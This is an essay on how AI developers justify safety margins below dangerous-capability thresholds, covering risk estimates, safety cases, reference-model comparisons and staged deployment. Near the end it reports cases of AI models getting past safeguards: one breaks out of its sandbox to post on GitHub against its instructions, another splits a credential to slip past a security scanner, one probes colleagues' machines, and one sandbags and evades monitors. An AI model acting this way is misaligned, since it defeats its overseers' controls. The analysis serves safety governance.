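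Numerical estimates also make it easier for critics to find the assumptions they disagree with. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that enables an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. It concludes that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase of 0.5 percentage points shows that the estimate assumes roughly 2 million deaths per epidemic. A reader who thinks that is too high can substitute another figure and recalculate the expected deaths.

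The cyber study by Murray and colleagues applies the same idea to nine types of attack. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success, and the damage. The models are Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the ones before it. Thousands of simulated runs turn the experts' ranges into a range for the total damage. The organisers can also use a model like this to see how much a disagreement changes the result. In the malware pilot, for example, Group A's average on the fourth puzzle was 58% and Group B's was 33%. If they agreed on everything else, Group A would expect about 1.8 times as much damage as Group B.

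*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also recommends Bayesian networks, and argues that thresholds should be numerical so that people know when they are approaching them. Few of the company thresholds it reviews contain numbers. One that does is Magic's, which covers a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws at least tenfold.

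Koessler and colleagues themselves set out several serious objections. There is little data from past incidents, people have a poor understanding of how AI systems fail, and estimates for rare disasters are unreliable in any field. A company can also use the uncertainty to get the figure it wants, "with an added veneer of plausibility". One participant in a public consultation that ran alongside the Oxford survey said that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability." In the outbreak forecasts, the median was 0.3% but a quarter of the panel gave 0.005% or less, a disagreement that a reader who sees only the median would miss.

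Both sides make concessions. Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions, not determine them, and they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers in their cyber study at this stage. On the other side, participants in the Oxford survey agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23), but they agreed almost as strongly that risk thresholds should inform release decisions (1.22). They were evenly balanced on whether exceeding such a threshold should automatically block a release (0.00).

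People still disagree about whether publishing unreliable numbers does more good than harm. It probably does more good, provided the range and the individual answers are published too. An expert who calls a risk "low" is also guessing, and readers can't tell from the word how uncertain the guess is. A high estimate is a good reason for a developer to widen a safety margin, but a low estimate alone shouldn't be enough to narrow one until the method has a record of success.

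Disasters are too rare to supply that record. If the yearly chance of a major epidemic is 0.3%, there is a 97% chance of a decade without one, and if it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore be weak evidence about which estimate was closer. Researchers can learn more from frequent events, such as test results, laboratory trials and reported cyberattacks. Experts' numbers deserve more trust if their 90% ranges contain the truth about nine times out of ten. If the ranges contain it only half the time, the critics are right about false precision. Researchers could also give the same evidence to several independent panels, as the malware pilot did by accident. If the panels' answers differ by more than the distance to the limit, the developer can't use the number to tell whether it is within the limit.

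## Arguing that the remaining distance is enough

Test scores and expert estimates don't settle whether a developer may release a model. Suppose a company's policy allows a release if the model is "sufficiently far" below a threshold, and the model scores 25% on a hacking test. Someone still has to explain why 25% is far enough. In other dangerous industries, developers write this explanation as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

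The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts: the objective, the arguments, the evidence, and the scope within which the conclusion holds. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise. A list of tests is not a safety case, because it doesn't explain why good results show that the system is safe. A company that shows it followed its own policy hasn't made a safety case either, unless it also justifies the policy.

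The objective can be a number or a phrase. In an illustration by Buhl and colleagues, a model is too risky if its chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more per year. That is a thousand times stricter than the British limit for transporting dangerous substances, and no current test could show that a model meets it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the phrase "no unacceptable cyber risk", because a number would suggest more rigour than the evidence supports. The phrase is more honest for now, but the people who sign the safety case must decide what "unacceptable" means.

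A safety case should also name the decision that depends on it, so that people know what should change if the argument turns out to be wrong. Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 arguing that its models were unable to scheme, meaning to pursue their own goals while hiding this from the developer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card cited the safety case, but the company's later framework described its approach to this kind of risk as exploratory.

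### The inability argument and how it fails

*Safety Cases* (2024), a report on justifying the safety of advanced AI, describes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, that it would not cause the harm even if it could, or that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged it safe. A margin below a capability threshold normally rests on the first kind, the inability argument. It has five premises:

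1. The threat requires certain abilities.
2. The tests cover those abilities.
3. The testing was strong enough to bring them out.
4. The model fell clearly short.
5. Nothing foreseeable will close the gap before the next assessment.

If all five hold, the model can't cause the harm for now, even without safeguards.

The first premise fails if attackers have an easier route than the one the developer studied. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest harmful routes, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. But governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may not know which route is easiest. AI might also make new kinds of attack possible, which developers can't test for until someone has thought of them. To guard against these, the developer would monitor the model after release and keep an emergency plan for taking it offline.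 Goemans and colleagues concede that the harm could happen before the developer responds, and that companies have strong incentives not to shut a model down.

Tests can also miss the ability that matters, which breaks the second premise. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI models that beat experts on written tests gave novices little measurable help with lab work. Conversely, a model with modest scores at finding software flaws and at exploiting them may be more useful than either score suggests to an attacker who needs to do both. Evaluators under pressure to launch may also choose tasks that the model does badly. One safeguard is to have outsiders check the choice of tasks. Another is to measure how well people of different skill levels do on the tasks without AI, so that a model's score can be matched to a level of human skill.

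The third premise can fail because of under-elicitation or because a model deliberately does badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning the model on worked solutions is the usual check for both, but *Safety Cases* lists several ways it can miss an ability. The model may be able to do the task by a method the solutions don't show, the solutions may be too few or too similar, or the training may go wrong.

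To support the fourth premise, a developer has to say what "clearly short" means. *Safety Cases* suggests testing easier versions of the dangerous task and its component steps. Suppose the threat is breaking into a live network, and a model can find a known flaw in a short program but not in a large one. The developer can then describe the margin as the steps that remain. This description has no unit of measurement, but other people can check it and see how many of those steps the next model can complete.

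The last premise fails when people improve the model, or when the model keeps learning after release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques. "Widely accessible" meant available to a moderately resourced group, without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. Anthropic included headroom in case somebody stole the model in the following months or modified it through the company's fine-tuning service, but admitted that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

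A chain of five premises is weaker than it looks. Goemans and colleagues note that their template treats each claim as simply true, and they suggest attaching probabilities instead. If a developer is 90% confident in each of five premises, and the premises are independent, the chance that all five hold is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the developer has to be about 99% confident in each premise. The premises are not really independent, since a team that gets one right is more likely to get the others right, so the true figure is probably higher than 59%. And if a premise fails, it doesn't follow that the model is dangerous. The developer has only lost its reason for saying that it isn't.

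### A short argument about a cyber threshold

In an invented example, a developer's threshold is reached when a model lets a person with no security training break into a water company's control systems as well as a trained junior professional could. The developer argues that its new model is far enough below this threshold for the next six months.

| Premise | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Abilities | An attacker has to find a flaw in the systems and write code that exploits it. | Records of past attacks, checked by a national cybersecurity agency |
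| 2. Coverage | Anyone who would solve less than 60% of 100 test tasks can't do this at a real water company. | JUDGEMENT ONLY: five experts agree, but nobody has compared the tasks with real break-ins |
| 3. Strength | The testers brought out nearly all of the model's ability. | Refusals removed, professional tools, fine-tuning; a second team added only 1 point |
| 4. Shortfall | Untrained people using the model solve 25% of the tasks. | Trial results; untrained people without AI solve 10%, junior professionals 60% |
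| 5. Duration | New methods will add at most 24 points in six months. | The largest six-month gain on a similar model was 12 points, doubled for caution |

Adding 24 points to 25% gives 49%, which is 11 points short of the 60% mark. But the 25% is an estimate from 100 tasks, and sampling error could put the true rate as high as about 34%. Adding 24 points to that gives 58%, which is still 2 points below the mark, so the argument holds.

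Doubling the 12-point gain in premise 5 is also a matter of judgement, but the gain itself was measured, whereas no measurement supports premise 2. The 60% mark is what junior professionals score, and the experts assume that a break-in takes at least that much skill. It may take less, since real water companies may have old software and weak passwords. If 50% is enough in practice, the argument fails once the developer allows for sampling error, even with the same model and test results.

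The developer could base premise 2 partly on evidence instead of judgement alone. It could build a realistic copy of a water company's network, ask people with different task scores to break in, and see at what score they begin to succeed. Until then, it should publish the experts' reasons for the 60% mark, because critics would want to challenge that number first.

### Comparing a model with one already judged safe

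A developer can sometimes avoid the full argument by showing that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one it has already judged safe. OpenAI reasoned partly this way when it found that its strengthened gpt-oss did worse overall than o3. This approach is attractive because comparing two models on the same tests is much easier than estimating how far either is from causing a catastrophe.

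Appendix 2 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has rules for this argument. The older model, called a "safe reference model", must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment. The developer also has to know enough about how it works, and have no other reasonable grounds for thinking its risk unacceptable. The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk under three conditions:

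- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on all the relevant light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the models, for example in their design or safeguards, could foreseeably add materially to the risk.

Under the Code, developers may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk. They must include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error and gaps in their information, but the Code again doesn't specify how wide.

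A developer can calculate the safety margin needed to allow for measurement error. Suppose the reference model scores 50% on a 200-question test and the new model scores 49%. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 5 points. The new model could therefore be almost 9 points better than the reference model, despite its lower score. To be 95% confident that the new model is no better, the developer would need it to score about 8 points lower. A longer test or a question-by-question comparison of the two models can reduce this margin. But the calculation covers only chance errors, so the developer still has to judge how much to add for things it doesn't know about the reference model.

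A model that passes this comparison gets less outside scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the rule that companies must have independent evaluators assess a model unless it is comparably safe or they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. For comparably safe models, the Code also waives the duty to give outside evaluators access for monitoring after release. The developer therefore uses its own light tests to show that it doesn't need more demanding external ones.

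Errors can also build up. If a developer compared each model with the one just before it and ignored a 2-point gain each time, the tenth model could be 18 points above the first. The requirement that a newer reference model have had a full assessment limits this drift, and a developer can prevent it by always comparing with the last model it tested thoroughly. If a reference model loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped, which is a long time to leave a model on sale when the main reason for thinking it safe has gone.

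Comparing a new model with one already assessed is of little use for the models that raise the most concern. A developer's most capable model is by definition better than anything it has already assessed. And if the new model and the earlier one both score 98% on an old benchmark, the scores can't show which is more dangerous.

### Saying when the argument would stop holding

Under Measure 7.2 of the Code, a company must tell the EU's AI Office how it decided to go ahead, including whether outside input informed the decision. In its justification, the company must also name the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold.

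In the water-company example, the developer could list four such conditions:

- Six months pass without a new assessment.
- Any new method adds more than 24 points to the score.
- The company starts to sell fine-tuning or publishes the weights.
- Somebody without training breaks into a comparable network with the model's help, or succeeds on a realistic copy of one after scoring below 60% on the tasks.

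Each condition corresponds to a premise, and somebody can check whether the condition has occurred. A condition such as "if the risk changes significantly" would be useless, because the company would have to repeat the whole argument to find out whether it applied. Buhl and colleagues illustrate a similar expiry rule with a hypothetical developer, which allows for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding and for a stated amount of further training, and has to prepare a new safety case once either allowance runs out.

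Other parts of the report to the AI Office help a reader test the premises. Under Measure 7.3, the company describes how it brought out the model's abilities and supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A reader can check these samples for fixable failures. The company also outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, which is directly relevant to whether the gap will last.

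Under Measure 4.2, the margin affects whether a company can go ahead. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, or reasonably foresees that it soon will be, it has to take appropriate measures before going ahead, such as adding safeguards or holding the model back, and then assess the risk again. A developer whose own forecast shows the water-company model reaching 60% next month therefore can't rely on today's 25%.

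### When a threshold cannot be ruled out

Sometimes a developer can't complete the inability argument but has no proof that the model is dangerous either. If Anthropic could not make the required showing, its rule was to act as though the model had passed the threshold. Under version 2.2 of its policy, it would then put the stronger safeguards in place and check that the model had not reached the next threshold up. Anthropic expected that it might be in this position for a long time, with models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold but for which it could not satisfy itself that they were below it.

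The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. Without it, weak tests would favour release, because a developer that learned little about its model would have little reason to restrict it. Under the rule, weak tests lead to stronger safeguards, so the developer has a reason to improve its tests.

A simple comparison of costs shows when this kind of precaution is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the model has passed the threshold, H the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth having when

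p × H > C

or, put differently, when p is greater than C / H. If they cost EUR 20 million and would prevent EUR 2 billion of expected harm, the developer should install them at any probability above 1%. It doesn't need to know p precisely, only that it can't confidently put p below 1%. However, the developer pays C, while most of H falls on other people. A company that counts only its own losses will demand much stronger evidence before it acts.

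Installing safeguards also changes the argument the developer has to make. The developer must now argue that people can't get past the safeguards to cause harm, rather than that the model is unable to cause harm. This claim needs its own evidence, such as attempts by skilled testers to defeat the safeguards.

Anthropic applied its rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had passed this threshold, but the model's knowledge and abilities in this area had improved so much that the company could no longer rule that out, as it had for earlier models. So it introduced its "ASL-3" safeguards, which protect against misuse of the model for such weapons and against theft of its weights by most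 non-state attackers.

OpenAI took the same approach two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as "High" in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model launched in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

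The question arose at the higher "Critical" level with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model reached this level, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached it.

| Decision | What the company concluded | What followed |
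|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out the weapons threshold | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No definitive evidence, but treated as "High" in biology and chemistry | Safeguards against biological misuse |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Treated as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution | Extra cyber safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 | Could not rule out "Critical" in cybersecurity | A pause in internal work that did not meet stronger controls |
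| GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | Reached "Critical" in cybersecurity | Limited access to the full cyber abilities |

The first three decisions allowed OpenAI to release its product, because the required safeguards were ready or nearly ready. With Astra, precaution also interrupted work inside the company. It was worth the trouble, because if OpenAI had waited for the definite finding, it would have worked on a "Critical" model under weaker controls for the 25 days after the first announcement.

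When a company says it "cannot rule out" a danger, outsiders learn little about how likely the danger is. The company could say this when the chance is 2% or when it is 60%. The same safeguards apply in both cases, so the difference may not matter for that release, but it matters a great deal for the next model, because at 60% the company should already be preparing for the next threshold up. Companies could publish a rough range, along with the premise that failed, since the remedy depends on the premise. A company that can't show its tests cover the threat needs better tests, but if the model did too well, it needs better safeguards.

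A developer can also weaken the precaution by changing what the safeguards have to achieve. On 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The previous version had excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and few companies could claim to stop a determined insider. But Anthropic set the standard itself and had to meet it within days of the change, so outsiders can reasonably ask whether it adjusted the standard to fit the safeguards it had ready.

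### Deciding that a threshold was not reached

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Earlier models had failed a checkpoint made up of software tasks lasting two to eight hours, which was enough to rule out the threshold. Opus 4.6 reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show that the model fell short. Anthropic said that ruling out the threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

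In one of these assessments, Anthropic surveyed 18 of its own employees about Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Most were heavy users of its programming tool, and none thought the model met the threshold. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools, and none thought it could. The second question is better for setting a margin because it covers improvements that people might make after the test.

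The obvious objection is that employees are judging their own company's product. Many have a financial stake in the company, and a "yes" would create work and expense for their colleagues. They may also know which answer management hopes for. The survey in the previous section gives some reason to worry, since people in the private sector were much less keen than others on notifying an independent body when a model exceeds a threshold.

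On the other hand, the employees, unlike outsiders, know what an entry-level researcher at Anthropic does all day and have used the model for that work. Enthusiastic users might also overrate a tool they like, which would make the survey more cautious. The direction of the bias is therefore unclear, and the unanimous answers are some evidence. They would be stronger evidence if the employees had answered anonymously, before learning what depended on the result.

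The sample was also small. Even if the 16 employees had been chosen at random, a result of 0 out of 16 would be compatible with about 17% of all staff thinking that the model could replace a researcher, because a sample of that size would still include none of them about 5% of the time. Those 17% might include the people who had found the best way to use the model. When setting a safety margin, one well-argued "yes" may be more informative than fifteen "no" answers from people who have never seen the model do the job.

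Anthropic could test the survey by giving the model tasks that new researchers did last year and asking senior staff to grade both sets of work without knowing which is which. If the model's work is clearly worse, the employees were right, and nobody has to trust their motives. Outside researchers could do the grading for tasks that aren't secret.

Anthropic did not rely on the survey alone. Its policy at the time required a written case for any model that crossed the threshold, identifying the main risks from misaligned goals in the model and explaining how the company had reduced them. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write sabotage risk reports, which cover much of the same material, for all later frontier models that were clearly more capable. It published the Opus 4.6 report alongside its finding that the model had not crossed the threshold.

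This was a sensible compromise, but it fits awkwardly with the company's own rule. When Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had passed a threshold, it acted as though the model had. With Opus 4.6, it said that confidently ruling out a threshold was becoming increasingly difficult, yet it decided that the model had not passed the threshold and still took some of the steps that passing it would have required. A strict reader of version 2.2 would question whether a subjective assessment amounts to the "required showing". If it does, a company can satisfy the rule whenever its staff agree with one another.

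The wording of the threshold can matter as much as the evidence. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic defined a threshold for AI research as compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI improves. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve.

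In the Opus 4.6 survey, the employees' median estimate was that the model had doubled their productivity. If the threshold is a doubling of researchers' output, their answers would have put the model at the threshold. If it is a doubling of the pace of progress, the model may be well below it, because research also depends on computation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that progress is proportional to the square root of researchers' output times the square root of computation. With computation fixed, doubling researchers' output would speed up progress by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, and doubling the pace would take a four-fold increase in output. If computation matters less than this, the threshold is closer. Nobody has measured the relationship well, so any claim that a model falls short of a two-fold speed-up depends on a judgement about how research works as well as a judgement about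 the model.

Anthropic revised its thresholds twice more in 2026, changing the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May and the one for automated research in July, each time to track the threat more closely. These may be real improvements, since the wrong ability can trigger a poorly worded threshold. But when a company redefines a threshold as its models approach it, the distance to it can grow even if the models don't change. Anthropic publishes marked-up versions showing its changes, which is good practice. It could also assess the next model against both the old and the new wording and publish both results. If the model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, readers would know that the finding depends on the revision.

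### The charge of unjustified confidence

Some critics think this way of arguing claims too much. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' policies as of early 2025. The paper is part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series that lets authors give their own views.

Their first complaint is that companies write as if a test result were the model's true ability. They show this by inserting the missing words into the companies' own sentences. Where Google DeepMind describes safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", they add that these are the models the company *assesses* to pose such risks. A test can show that a model has an ability, but failing the test doesn't show that the model lacks it. A policy that acts only on detected abilities therefore doesn't cover a dangerous model whose abilities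 the tests missed.

Collman and colleagues also object that companies list the dangers they can foresee instead of estimating the total risk. Anthropic's policy required a compelling case that it had left out no threat that posed a substantial risk, yet it left out highly persuasive AI because the danger was not well enough understood. They argue that poor understanding of a danger is no reason to assume it is small. They compare AI companies with mature industries, which assume that they have missed something important and plan for it. They want companies to estimate the probability of catastrophe from all sources, including unknown ones, and to stop when the estimated risk exceeds the benefits. They suspect that companies avoid this because an honest figure would be alarming.

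The best reply to those who ask for a figure is that nobody can calculate it. Goemans and colleagues rejected a numerical objective for this reason, and they claim only that a safety case exposes hidden assumptions, not that it guarantees safety. On this view, publishing a written argument with a weak second premise is better than releasing a model without stating any premises. Developers can also allow for what they have missed without quantifying it, by setting thresholds lower than seems necessary and watching for surprises after release.

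The reply is persuasive about precise numbers, but much of the criticism still applies. Without a reliable probability, a company can still write "our tests did not detect this ability" instead of "the model lacks this ability", and it can say what it will do if a danger nobody listed appears. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to plan its finances for a possible pause, a kind of preparation that helps whatever the danger turns out to be.

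Some of the criticism is also out of date. Since the review, the EU's Code has required companies that sign it to estimate risks and justify their margins, and Anthropic says its Risk Reports, introduced in 2026, quantify risk across all its deployed models. But the Code still accepts estimates in words, and a company can estimate each known risk carefully yet leave out the unknown ones.

Safety engineers have faced a similar problem, because reviewers of a safety case tend to check the argument in front of them and overlook what it omits. After analysing the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that reviewers would concentrate on how the system could fail. *Safety Cases* adapts the idea to AI. A regulator would have a competent outside group argue that the model is dangerous, fund the group well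 enough to match the developer's effort, and hear both sides before deciding. In the water-company example, the outside group would start by questioning the basis for the 60% mark.

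## Writing cautious stages into the deployment plan

Even when testing can't show how far a model is from danger, the developer can limit the harm that follows if it has misjudged the model. It can release the model in steps. Fortune (2025) describes staged deployment as releasing a model in various stages and evaluating it along the way, for example by giving it to a small group of testers before a larger set of users. A rough formula shows where the margin comes from:

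expected harm = number of users × share who cause serious harm × harm per case

The developer can't measure the last two quantities well, but it chooses the first. Suppose it would accept the harm it expects from 100,000 users but starts with 300. If its estimates of the other two quantities are both ten times too low, the expected harm is still less than a third of the amount it would accept.

This works for harms that add up, such as fraud or ordinary hacking. It works less well when one user could cause a catastrophe, because that user might be among the 300. In that case, the developer also has to choose the users carefully or keep the dangerous ability switched off.

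Measure 5.1 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists staged access as an example of a safeguard. A company might open its API (the connection through which customers' software uses the model) only to vetted users, widen access as monitoring results come in, or hold back the weights at first. Because staged access is only an example, a company that signs the Code may release a model to everyone at once if it can justify the risk in some other way.

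### What each stage has to specify

Each stage of a deployment plan specifies who can use the model, what it can do, which safeguards apply, and the condition for moving to the next stage. A usable plan also covers monitoring, the condition for returning to an earlier stage, and who decides. The table gives an invented plan for a model that is good at hacking.

| | Staff | Vetted testers | Public |
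|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 employees | 300 security specialists with checked identities | 100,000 customers |
| Abilities | all, on an isolated network | all, on systems the testers own | finding and repairing flaws, but not writing attacks |
| Safeguards | no internet access, encrypted weights | misuse filters, signed terms of use | refusals, misuse filters, tighter limits on suspicious accounts |
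| Monitoring | every session | every session, plus interviews with testers | automatic checks on all sessions, staff review of flagged ones |
| Move on if | monitors catch all of 100 planted violations | eight weeks pass, monitors catch all of 100 planted misuse attempts, and outside experts fail to defeat the filters | (last stage; permission lapses after six months without new tests) |
| Go back if | the model gets out of the isolated network | staff confirm one case of serious misuse | a working way around the filters stays open for 24 hours |
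| Who decides to move on | head of safety | safety committee, after an outside review | safety committee renews permission |

The plan restricts the model's abilities as it opens access to more users. The public never gets the attack functions, so the developer doesn't have to infer how 100,000 strangers would use them from how 300 specialists did.

Expanding a deployment should require more people's agreement than rolling it back. A committee can take a week to decide whether to widen access, but the engineer on duty at night should be able to cut it off alone. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's safety policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. This procedure is clear, but it lets the people responsible for revenue overrule the people responsible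 for safety. The value of the safety margin then depends on whether the board committee would step in.

METR compared twelve companies' policies and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight.

### Setting a conservative milestone

A milestone is the condition for moving on. Like a warning point, it should be fixed before anyone has seen the results.

The milestone should also require positive evidence, because a lack of complaints may only mean that nobody was looking, or that the person misusing the model did not want to report it. In the invented plan, colleagues pretend to misuse the model 100 times without telling the monitoring team. If the monitors miss 3% of these attempts, they have only a 5% chance of catching all 100, so a perfect result is good evidence that they miss fewer than 3%. Real attackers may be more inventive than colleagues,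 so the developer should ask outsiders to write some of the attempts.

Permission to run a deployment stage should expire unless somebody renews it. Without an expiry date, a busy team leaves the stage running because continuing it requires no decision. With an expiry date, the team has to produce fresh evidence to keep the model at its current stage.

The last requirement is that each stage leave enough time to reverse it. Suppose serious misuse usually comes to light after three weeks, and the developer needs another week to confirm it and withdraw access. If the developer starts with 300 users and multiplies the number by ten every two weeks, it will have 30,000 by the time it can act on what the first 300 did. In this example, each stage should last at least four weeks.

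OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a good example of a condition for going back, although it applies to training and testing inside the company. Automatic monitors send a highest-priority alert when a model has probably violated a critical security boundary. The safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if nobody has proved that it's dangerous. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern, so the whole process should take about an hour.

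### What 300 clean users show

Suppose the 300 vetted testers use the model for eight weeks and the developer finds no serious misuse. If a share p of users would misuse the model, and they act independently, the chance of seeing no case among 300 is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below about 1%. A quick way to get the same answer is to divide 3 by the number of users.

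One percent of 100,000 users would be 1,000 cases. The true figure may well be zero, but the clean stage isn't enough to distinguish zero from 1,000. If 100 of the 100,000 users would misuse the model, a group of 300 drawn at random would still have a 74% chance of including none of them.

| Users with no serious misuse | 95% upper limit | Cases this would allow among 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|
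| 300 | about 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 10 |

The upper limit for the public is higher than the table suggests, because vetted users are less likely to misuse the model. The developer has checked their identities, many could lose their jobs, and they know somebody is watching. If vetting keeps out nine in ten of the people who would misuse the model, such people could be about ten times as common among the public, which would raise the limit from 1,000 cases to 10,000. Nobody knows the real difference, so the developer has to judge it.

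Missed cases loosen the limit further. If the monitors detect only half of serious misuse, zero detected cases among 300 users is compatible with a true share of about 2%. Misuse that takes six months to prepare won't show up in eight weeks.

Failures that tests miss are a practical concern for recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers told GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI had relied on several of its own tests that found no failures. One test, described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), tempts a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence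 of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The caution is correct and should have been in the original card.

A small stage reveals common problems better than rare ones. If a filter blocks legitimate work for 5% of users, a stage with 300 users will almost certainly reveal it. The developer can also learn how long staff take to review an alert and whether the off switch works. For rare misuse, keeping the stage to 300 users mainly limits exposure, and the evidence has to come from planted attempts at misuse and from skilled testers.

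### Use inside the company

A model's first users are usually the developer's own staff, often months before any release. They may give it access to the company's code and computing clusters, and its safety training may be unfinished. Company policies have been slow to cover this stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to models released outside the company. It covers internal use only "in some cases", where the concern is that a model could get around oversight.

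OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one internal stage in detail. OpenAI had given a limited group of staff a model built to work alone for very long periods. When it hit a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models had stopped. In one test, its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and posted the results on GitHub.

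In another case, a security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while the program ran. Each step might have looked harmless to a monitor that checks one action at a time.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had caught none of this. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. Then it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention.

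The small first stage worked, because OpenAI found the failures while few people were using the model. The condition for restoring access was weaker, because OpenAI described it only afterwards and the replay covered failures it already knew about. The label "low severity" is also open to dispute, since an outside reviewer might have called either of two missed cases a near miss. In one, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried to get into some that belonged to other employees. In the other, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, which failed only because it timed out.

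Going back also didn't undo everything. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The leaked method was a harmless training technique. If it had been a working attack on common software, closing the post would have made little difference.

OpenAI applied stricter conditions to internal use of GPT-6 Astra. A version of the model had to pass "blocking" alignment tests, where a failure stops internal use, and then go through a restricted period before staff could use it more widely for programming. The Preparedness Framework had already committed the company to safeguards during development for a model at the "Critical" level, but the blocking tests and the restricted period were new. OpenAI has not published the pass marks for the tests.

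### Conditions for resuming paused training

A pause needs an exit condition as much as a release does. Without one, a developer may restart because the pause has become too expensive. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026.

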